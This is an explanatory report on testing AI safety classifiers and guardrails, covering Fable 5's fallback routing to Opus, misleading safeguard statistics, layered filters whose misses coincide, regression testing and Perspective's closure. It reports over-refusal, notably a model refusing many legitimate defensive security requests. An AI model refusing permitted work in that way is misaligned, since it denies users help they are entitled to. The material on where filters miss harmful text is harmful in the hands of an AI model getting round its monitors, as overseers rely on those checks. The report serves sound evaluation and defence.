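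Anthropic's argument for secrecy had some merit, but outsiders could not have checked the claim about false positives. Testers can count visible fallbacks, but when interference is hidden they see only a poor answer, which the model might have given anyway. Users who don't know about the interference also have no reason to report it.

Even visible fallbacks are easy to miss in an application built on Claude. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that Anthropic's API returns a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback for that request. If there is a fallback and a classifier acts before Fable 5 has written anything, a streamed answer begins with Opus. Later turns may also go straight to Opus with no marker in the text. The usage record reliably shows which model answered, so developers should log it for every turn.

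The guide also states that a model's own refusal can have the same stop reason as a classifier's block, but Anthropic's page on streaming refusals describes the model's refusal as ordinary text. The category that comes with a block is worth saving along with the stop reason, though the category field can be empty.

One false alarm can affect more than one message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company's apps stay on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the original request is still in the conversation, it may trigger the classifier again. The checks also cover files, search results and Claude's memory of earlier chats, so text the user never typed can cause a fallback. A tester who sends only single questions will miss both effects.

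After launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and later restored it with a new classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Updates in August and September reduced false positives. The newer version still uses fallback models, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

Some Opus models now have their own fallbacks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes research requests in areas such as virology to Opus 5, and both models pass higher-risk cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

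### What Anthropic's percentages count

Each of Anthropic's published figures has a different denominator:

| Published | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | under 5% | share of all Fable 5 sessions in which safeguards triggered |
| August 2026 | about 85% fewer | biology-related fallbacks, compared with before the update |
| September 2026 | 60% fewer | false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards |

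The 5% includes harmful requests that the classifiers correctly flagged, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It is also a share of sessions, which can each contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and each affected session had one flag, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of requests. But nearly all of a biologist's sessions might have been affected. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5 refused almost all biology and cybersecurity questions.

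The 85% figure comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August. It is based on Anthropic's own testing across its products and covers only biology-related fallbacks. Updating the 5% figure for all sessions would require knowing how many fallbacks concerned biology. If biology accounted for half of the affected sessions, and affected sessions fell in proportion to fallbacks, 5% would become about 2.9%. If it accounted for a fifth, 5% would become about 4.2%.

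News coverage blurred these distinctions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) included the 85% figure in its September report on Fable 5.1, although Anthropic had announced it for Fable 5 in August. Axios also wrote that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives. If, for example, 70 of every 100 interventions were false positives, removing 60% of those false positives would reduce total interventions by only 42%.

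### Fewer fallbacks and the missing detection rate

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should flag, consulted experts, created new training data and retrained the classifier. Everyday health questions, such as how to interpret lab results, should now cause far fewer fallbacks. Fable 5 still hands over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

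A fall of 85% in fallbacks is compatible with very different detection rates. Here are two invented outcomes for 100,000 biology requests, 200 of them harmful:

| | Before the update | After, detection unchanged | After, detection worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 198 | 198 | 120 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 79,802 | 11,802 | 11,880 |
| Total fallbacks | 80,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
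| Detection rate | 99% | 99% | 60% |

Users would see the same improvement either way. Because harmful requests are so rare, even a serious loss of detection barely changes the total.

Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, meaning research that could serve either good or harmful ends. This is somewhat reassuring, but "generally" could mean 99% or 85%. To settle the matter, readers would need both classifiers' detection rates on the same set of harmful requests, and the number of requests that the old one caught and the new one missed. Anthropic could publish these figures without publishing the requests, though it might reasonably worry that a low rate would encourage attackers.

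Changes to the rules complicate the comparison. Anthropic attributes part of the 60% fall in cybersecurity false positives to a new policy that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Flagging a request to find a vulnerability, which was correct under the old policy, now counts as a false positive. The rest of the fall may reflect a more accurate classifier. The new biology rules could also have reduced false positives by changing which requests are allowed. A tester can separate the effect of new rules from that of a better classifier by reporting separate results for requests whose correct verdict changed.

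The evidence about detection at launch covers only cybersecurity. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, and the model complied with none of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a general way around the safeguards during a brief test. Neither result shows how the biology classifier has performed since August.

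### Benchmark scores that mix two models

Fallbacks also make it harder to measure how capable Fable 5 is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from several independent testers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score fell to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

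If both scores come from the same set of answers, the classifiers flagged between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. The lower figure is the difference between the scores, which is the share Opus must have answered correctly. The upper figure is everything except the 55.56% that Fable 5 itself answered correctly. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it did answer, so its low score is no evidence that it is bad at science.

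The right score depends on what the reader wants to know. A developer who has set up the fallback can expect about 93%, although Opus supplied many of the answers. Without the fallback, 56% is more realistic. Neither score suits a researcher studying Fable 5's own abilities, and scoring only the questions it answered would leave out most of the biology questions.

An overall average can hide the problem. On the Vals Index, which combines several tests, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index and included the answers from Opus in the score.

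On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. Tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus had a pass rate of 17.6%, but they may have been harder. The article gives a combined rate of 22.0% and reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. If all of those had gone to Opus, the combined rate would have been about 21.0%, so the figures probably don't all cover the same tasks.

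### Refusals of defensive security work

Safeguards of this kind are a particular problem for security specialists, because defending a computer system involves studying attacks on it. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) measured how often this leads to refusals, using 2,390 real interactions from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests therefore came from people with a legitimate purpose. Campbell works for Scale, which supplies data and evaluations for AI developers.

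The model refused 12.2% of the requests, or about 290. Refusals were most common for some of the most useful kinds of work:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Securing a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Requests that contained attack-related words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Campbell concludes that the model relied on vocabulary more than intent. That may be right, but the task could also explain the difference, since people who analyse malware use those words far more than people who read logs, and their requests are riskier to answer. Separating the two effects would require changing the words while keeping the task the same, much as Hartmann and colleagues did in their controlled swaps of identity terms.

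Explaining that the work was authorised didn't help. The model refused 21.8% of requests with such statements and 13.7% after the researchers removed them. Campbell says the test rewrote requests that the model had already refused, but the initial refusal rate for those would have been 100%, so the 21.8% must come from a different set. It is understandable that a model gives these statements little weight, since an attacker could make them too.

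Campbell's study measured the model's own refusals, not how often a separate filter, such as Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, diverts the same kind of work. It also contains no requests from attackers, so it can't show how much harm the refusals prevented.

### The case for caution, and the objections

Anthropic defends its cautious settings mainly by arguing that a false alarm annoys a user, whereas help with a biological weapon could contribute to a catastrophe. Legitimate and dangerous requests often can't be told apart from their text alone. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also expects skilled attackers to present dangerous work as ordinary research. It therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and argues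 that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

A fallback strengthens this argument because it makes a false alarm less harmful. Suppose that missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Under the rule for setting thresholds, the classifier should then block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If the user gets a good answer from Opus instead of a refusal, a false alarm might be only a tenth as bad, and the threshold would fall to about 0.01%. The calculation assumes that Opus would help an attacker much less than Fable 5 would, and Anthropic chose Opus for that reason.

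Rerouting affects legitimate users very unevenly, though. Someone asking about a blood test may not notice the difference between Fable 5 and Opus, but a scientist designing a drug may need abilities that Opus lacks. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research. Developers can also switch to other providers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

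Users also pay for some false alarms. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before Fable 5 had written anything. It now charges for these blocks in biology, distillation and frontier model development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic chose these categories because their false-positive rates are the lowest, but it doesn't give the rates. A user whose harmless biology question falls back to Opus can pay for both the blocked request and the answer.

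Objections to ChatGPT's router have more to do with respect and honesty. Some users found it patronising that a stricter model took over when they expressed an emotion. Lex argues that OpenAI treats everyone it diverts as a possible crisis case by describing the router as a safeguard for acute distress, and that people who paid for one model received another without notice. OpenAI can fairly answer that missing a suicidal user is far worse than a change of tone. That justifies diverting some harmless messages, but it doesn't justify having ChatGPT name the new model only when asked. A notice would also have helped OpenAI find false alarms, since users can't report a switch they don't know about.

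Anthropic now offers verification programs for security teams and life sciences organisations, which give approved applicants less restrictive safeguards. Campbell similarly recommends using authorisation that the system can check, instead of a claim in the prompt. Verification gives the safeguards information that no classifier can get from the text, and could reduce false alarms without lowering the detection rate for everyone else. It will probably work best for established organisations. A student in a security competition, or a biologist without an institution, may find it much harder to prove a legitimate purpose.

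## Testing the assembled application, and testing it again after changes

A developer who has tested every filter, guard model and router separately still doesn't know how often the whole application will fail. Two filters may miss the same harmful texts, in which case the second one adds little. They may also block different harmless texts, so the application blocks more harmless texts than either filter would alone.

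### Misses that coincide

Red Hat, a software company, tested two filters on the same prompts in *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026). About half of the prompts were harmless, and the rest were attempts to override a model's instructions.

| Filter | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Median time | 95% of checks finish within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 16.5% | 3.3% | 14 ms | 21 ms |
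| Small classifier | 82.3% | 2.3% | 45 ms | 294 ms |

Red Hat suggests combining the two kinds of filter. If a flag from either one blocks a prompt, the pair would detect between 82.3% and 98.8% of the harmful prompts. The lower figure applies if the classifier already catches everything the patterns catch, and the higher one if the two never catch the same prompt. The false-positive rate would be between 3.3% and 5.6%. The filters' separate scores can't narrow these ranges, so they don't show whether the patterns are worth adding.

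Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the share of harmful texts that get past two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the filters' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both filters miss exactly the same texts. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, two filters that each miss 5% would both miss 25 if ρ is 0, about 260 if it is 0.5, and 500 if it is 1.

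A shared blind spot is enough to make two filters' misses correlated. Suppose that 10% of harmful texts are in a regional dialect, and that each filter misses 40% of those and 1.1% of the rest, or 5% overall. If the misses are independent within each group, both filters miss 16% of the dialect texts and about 1.6% of all harmful texts. That is over six times the 0.25% a developer would get by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

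In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured such overlaps in filters that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database. One filter consisted of 174 text patterns, and the others were general-purpose language models used as judges. The test included 560 actions that the filters should have blocked.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
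|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The result for the two judges corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The patterns were less accurate than either judge, but pairing them with a judge left a quarter as many joint misses as pairing two judges. Choosing judges from different companies brought no clear benefit.

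Improving one filter can also leave the application no safer. Yang added patterns for cloud services, which reduced the pattern filter's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human reviewer as misses. But every group of three judges would have caught all the actions that the new patterns caught.

Text patterns won't always complement a judge so well. The developers had tuned these patterns on some of the test actions, and on a collection they hadn't used for tuning, the patterns missed 52.9%. On risky commands collected by another team, the patterns and judges missed the same commands much more often. Also, nobody in the study adapted actions to evade the filters.

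Testers also have to decide how to count cases that a judge refers to a human. One judge had a miss rate of 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. The lower figure is fair only if the application has a person review each referral before the action goes ahead.

The simplest way to measure joint misses is to turn off blocking in a test environment, run every filter on every harmful probe, and count the probes that all of them miss. Ordinary logs can't supply this count, because once one filter blocks a request, later filters may never receive it. The developer should then repeat the test with blocking turned on, because the application can fail to block a request that a filter has correctly flagged.

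### False alarms that add up

If a flag from any filter blocks a request, every added filter can create new false alarms. For k filters with independent errors and a false-positive rate of f each, the application's rate is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If three filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they block about 3%, or 2,970 out of 100,000. If all three always flagged the same requests, the rate would stay at 1%. Overlapping errors reduce false alarms, but they also let more harmful requests get past all three filters.

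A developer could require two of the three filters to agree before blocking. If the filters' errors were independent, this would lower the false-positive rate to about 0.03%. But if each filter missed 5% of harmful texts, the application would miss about 0.7%, compared with 0.01% when any one flag is enough. Positively correlated errors would raise these rates, so the developer would have to measure the voting rule's error rates too.

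Some safeguards also change the text that the next one receives, which makes calculations from separate tests even less reliable. Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled seven safeguards around an older open model. Based on separate measurements of the safeguards, the system should have refused 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%, even though four of the seven had thresholds chosen to block only 1% of a set of general instructions. The harmless prompts came from sets that mirror harmful requests or provoke unnecessary refusals, so users with everyday questions would probably see far fewer refusals.

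### An audit of how often filters agree

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, measured agreement between three guard models on about 300,000 sentences from web pages. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The correction matters because two filters that each pass a random 95% of texts would agree about 90% of the time by chance. Their kappa would be 0, on a scale where 1 means that two filters always agree.

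Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, a guard model based on Mistral-7B, had a kappa of 0.604. Llama Guard 3 agreed much less with both, at 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard. This low agreement doesn't show that Llama Guard would be a good second filter. Kappa includes agreement on harmless texts and doesn't measure which model is right, so a developer can't use it in place of ρ. The models are also designed to detect different harms. On one large subset of the sentences, 69% of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy.

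The audit also covered four pretraining filters, which remove unwanted text from the data used to train a language model. Of the sentences that passed all four, MD-Judge flagged 2,948 for toxicity or harmful representation. A sentence that a pretraining filter misses may affect what the model learns, but it doesn't then go to the guardrail, so these aren't cases of a second layer catching what the first missed.

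MD-Judge may also have been wrong about many of those sentences. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 500 and would have kept 91.3% of the content that guardrails flagged. This isn't a false-positive rate for the guardrails in a chatbot, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed and the annotators were deciding whether to remove text from training data.

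Guard models may also share false alarms. All three flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people (68% against 44% for Qwen3Guard). Stranisci and colleagues interpret this as over-flagging of a marginalised group. But matching sentences against a simple list of sexual words produced a similar gap, 77% against 49%, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of web page in the sample. Swapping identity terms within the same sentences would help separate the two explanations.

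### What component tests leave out

A component test usually sends one short text directly to one filter, but an application may combine several messages, add documents and stream the answer. Microsoft warns that an application's design can affect how its filtering behaves. Each situation below needs its own probes and log entries.

| Situation | What to test | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Long or split text | harmful and harmless passages in short and long documents | length sent, length checked, and a score for each piece |
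| Several turns | requests whose meaning depends on an earlier message | which messages each filter received |
| Retrieved documents | the same request with no document, a relevant one and an irrelevant one | document versions, and whether each filter received them |
| Tool results | harmful and harmless results from the same tool | the proposed call, the result, the verdict on each, and whether the call ran |
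| Streamed answers | answers that become harmful early or late | streaming mode, text already shown, and the reason the answer ended |
| Timeouts | a filter that is slow or switched off | waiting time, any error, and whether the application released the text |

Every entry also needs a request number shared by all the components, along with the component's name, version, score, threshold and action. Without these, an owner may be unable to tell where a refusal came from. Yoshioka (2025), a developer who uses Microsoft's service, reported that even with all content filters turned off, one spelling of a Japanese sweet's name led to a refusal while another didn't. The refusal may have come from the model or from a filter outside the developer's control.

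A long text may get a low score only because the filter didn't check the harmful part. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. Testers could distinguish this problem from a classification error by recording how much of the text the filter checked.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that a guard model that checks an agent's actions against a policy had a higher error rate when there were more than nine steps. Of the 1,091 errors in the main test, 90.3% were misses. The model sometimes overlooked conditional rules or a missing confirmation at the end, which a test of isolated steps might not reveal.

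*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guardrails and found that adding a single harmless document to the context changed some of their verdicts, even though the document was irrelevant to the request.

A test can also give a filter information it won't have once deployed. In Yang's study, a DeepSeek model missed seven of 87 harmful actions when it received only the actions. It missed none when it also received human-written descriptions, which often named the danger. Testers should send the filter exactly the fields the application will send.

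The finish reason of a streamed answer may not show whether the answer is complete. Eley (2024), in *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, reported that when a filter ran asynchronously (alongside the stream), some answers from Microsoft's service ended too soon but had the finish reason "stop", which normally marks a complete answer. This is one developer's report, and the cause isn't clear. Testers can check another application for the problem by running the same probes in both streaming modes and comparing the answers.

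Timeouts can also let text through unchecked, so Microsoft advises developers to look for an error in the filter's results. The classifier in Red Hat's test took a median of 45 milliseconds per check, but about one check in 20 took 294 milliseconds or more. An application that waited 250 milliseconds and then released the text would leave at least 5% of requests unchecked on that computer, and the classifier's detection rate wouldn't reflect this.

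### A regression test

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to find what has become worse. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper about a guard model for answers, shows why the test needs both harmful and harmless probes. The developers relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe and trained the model on them. This halved the false-positive rate but lowered the detection rate by 17 percentage points, because they hadn't included matching unsafe answers and the model began classifying whole subjects as safe. A test with only harmless probes would have missed the drop in detection.

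The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the change, run a fixed probe set and save every verdict and score.
2. After the change, run the same set with the same settings.
3. Run a fresh probe set on both versions, if the old one is still available.
4. Compare the verdicts probe by probe, with harmful and harmless probes kept separate.

The fixed set makes results comparable over time. But developers gradually tune their systems to it, so the fresh set is a better guide to performance on new texts. Running the versions from before and after a change on the same fresh set keeps the tester from mistaking harder probes for a worse filter.

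Suppose that a developer updates a filter and runs 500 harmful probes:

| | New version flags | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 438 | 22 |
| Old version misses | 8 | 32 |

The detection rate falls from 92.0% to 89.2%. If the developer treated these as results from two separate sets of 500 probes, the difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.13). A paired comparison uses only the 30 probes whose verdict changed. If neither version were better, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way. For b changes in one direction and c in the other, the exact form of McNemar's test gives

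p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. (If b and c are equal, p is simply 1.) With 22 and 8, p is about 0.016, so the fall is probably real.

The developer should then read the 22 new misses. If 15 of them are Spanish requests about fraud, the update may have created a blind spot, which new probes of that kind can confirm. The overall detection rate could stay the same despite such a problem, because 15 new catches in English would offset 15 new misses in Spanish.

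Some verdicts would have changed even without the update. In Yang's study, judging the same actions one at a time instead of in batches changed roughly 10% to 16% of the verdicts. A developer can estimate how much variation to expect by running the old version twice with identical settings.

Labels also need checking before anyone calls a changed verdict a regression. *HaloGuard 2.0* examined 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of its model and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some overlap. Developers have an interest in blaming the benchmark, so it's better if the people reviewing the labels don't know which version gave which verdict.

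### Recording the version that actually ran

A regression test is hard to interpret if the tester doesn't know what changed. The record of each test run should include the versions of the main model, guard model and embedding model, and the thresholds, policy, instructions, routes and software libraries. As with Claude's fallbacks, it should also include the model name that the provider returns with each answer.

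Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the returned model name was the only sign of the switch. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another, so an apparent difference between the collections could have come from the models.

A newer version may be stricter or more permissive, and the setup can matter as much as the version. The table covers 560 harmful and 379 harmless actions and counts actions referred to a human as caught.

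| Model and test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, confirmed version | 21 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, earlier test | 38 | 6 |

A developer can learn what an upgrade does only by running both versions in the same setup. Sonnet 4.6 had only 6 false alarms in the earlier test, which used different instructions and batches, so the top two rows alone don't establish that Sonnet 5 is far more permissive than Sonnet 4.6. The version in the earlier test comes from the operator's notes, so an unrecorded switch could also have contributed to the low count.

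### The closure of Perspective

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another service. The closure affects researchers as well as website operators. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including some that used its scores to filter training data or evaluate language models.

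Their main complaint about reproducibility is that Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users choose a fixed version or publishing a full record of changes. Jigsaw announced updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all there. Two researchers could therefore send the same text to the service at different times and get different scores without knowing why.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports a large effect from rescoring old texts with a newer version of Perspective. According to Hartmann and colleagues, about 10,000 prompts in the RealToxicityPrompts dataset changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring the same answers from 37 language models also changed their ranking on a toxicity benchmark. Harsh and colleagues compared guard models using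 Perspective's labels for RealToxicityPrompts, so the error rates they reported may depend on which version of Perspective produced the labels.

Toxicity classifiers need updates to stay accurate, because slang and coded language change. But when an update has no version number, researchers can't repeat an old measurement or tell whether scores changed because of the texts or the classifier. After the closure, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to check old results by rerunning the measurements.

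Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These will help researchers compare new classifiers with Perspective, but they don't cover a particular website's comments. Before the closure, a website operator should save Perspective's scores for a sample of its own comments, along with the date, settings and threshold. It can then run the replacement on the same comments to see which decisions change. People should label the comments where they do, because Perspective's decisions aren't necessarily correct. The old threshold probably won't suit the new scores.

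Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new research use models with published weights and clear versions. Researchers can keep using such a model if its provider closes, but someone still has to run it and decide when to update it. They also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are easier to document because Jigsaw published more about it than most competitors publish about their services. A closed service may therefore have fewer known problems only because it is harder to inspect.

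### Estimating errors in private traffic

Regression tests use texts that the tester is allowed to read. Real users may send different texts, and privacy rules or contracts may prevent anyone from reading them. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman of Microsoft propose having a second model estimate whether each of the guardrail's verdicts is correct.

The second model, called a correctness model, receives a text and the guardrail's verdict. It learns from public texts with known labels, so nobody has to label private messages. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, the researchers held out each of 13 datasets in turn, as Fomin did. They tested three guard models, and the table shows the best result for each, which in all three cases came from GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its instructions.

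| Guard model | Guard model's accuracy | Correctness model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% |

A system that trusted every verdict would be right as often as the guard model, so the difference between the columns is the improvement. With only two possible verdicts, judging one to be wrong is the same as choosing the other, so GPT-5.4 was in effect classifying the texts itself. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using a more capable classifier, which may share some of the guard model's blind spots.

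The method can also help choose which verdicts need another check. Smaller correctness models that gave a probability could rank verdicts from most to least reliable. The guard models were wrong on about 33% to 44% of the combined test texts. If the application accepted only the highest-ranked verdicts and kept their error rate to 10%, it could accept 24% to 36% of all verdicts. A stronger automated checker could handle the rest, if privacy rules allow it.

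Faulkner and colleagues don't recommend using the scores to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy. Even in the best case, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. A dashboard that shows 90% of verdicts as probably correct could therefore be badly misleading.

Some privacy rules prevent even another model from reading the text. For this case, the researchers removed personal details, turned each text into a vector of ones and zeros and added random noise. The correctness model's improvement then shrank to between −0.5 and 3.1 points. With errors limited to 10%, the application could keep 14% of one guard model's verdicts and under 2% of those from the other two. This form of monitoring can't yet replace labelled tests. The study used only public datasets, so how well the method works on real private traffic is unknown. A company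 could ask some users for permission to review their messages, though those who agree may not be typical.

### Reporting a blind spot

A public report should give enough detail for buyers and users to judge the risk without supplying a collection of harmful texts. For example:

"Version 2.1 of the filter, tested on 1 October 2026 at a threshold of 0.5, missed 21 of 50 harmful requests about fraud in Spanish (42%; 95% interval 29% to 56%). Its average miss rate was 8%. It wrongly flagged 2 of 50 similar harmless requests."

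The tester gives the harmful texts to the provider and, where useful, to approved researchers who agree to keep them secure. It makes sense to tell the provider before publishing, so that it has time to fix the filter. The tester can then repeat the test with fresh probes and publish the miss rates from both tests. If the provider doesn't respond, users may still need to know about the weakness. The tester can warn them by publishing only the broad category of text that the filter misses and the measured miss rate, which gives an attacker little help.

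Keeping texts private makes the results harder to check. Hartmann and colleagues accepted this drawback when they released scores and record numbers instead of the texts. Other researchers have to obtain the original datasets to reconstruct the test, and some records may have disappeared. The record numbers can also lead people to harmful material that is still online.

For a new test set, an independent reviewer can examine a random sample under restricted access and publish how often they agree with the labels. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The reviewer can then confirm that a later test used the same probes without anyone making them public.
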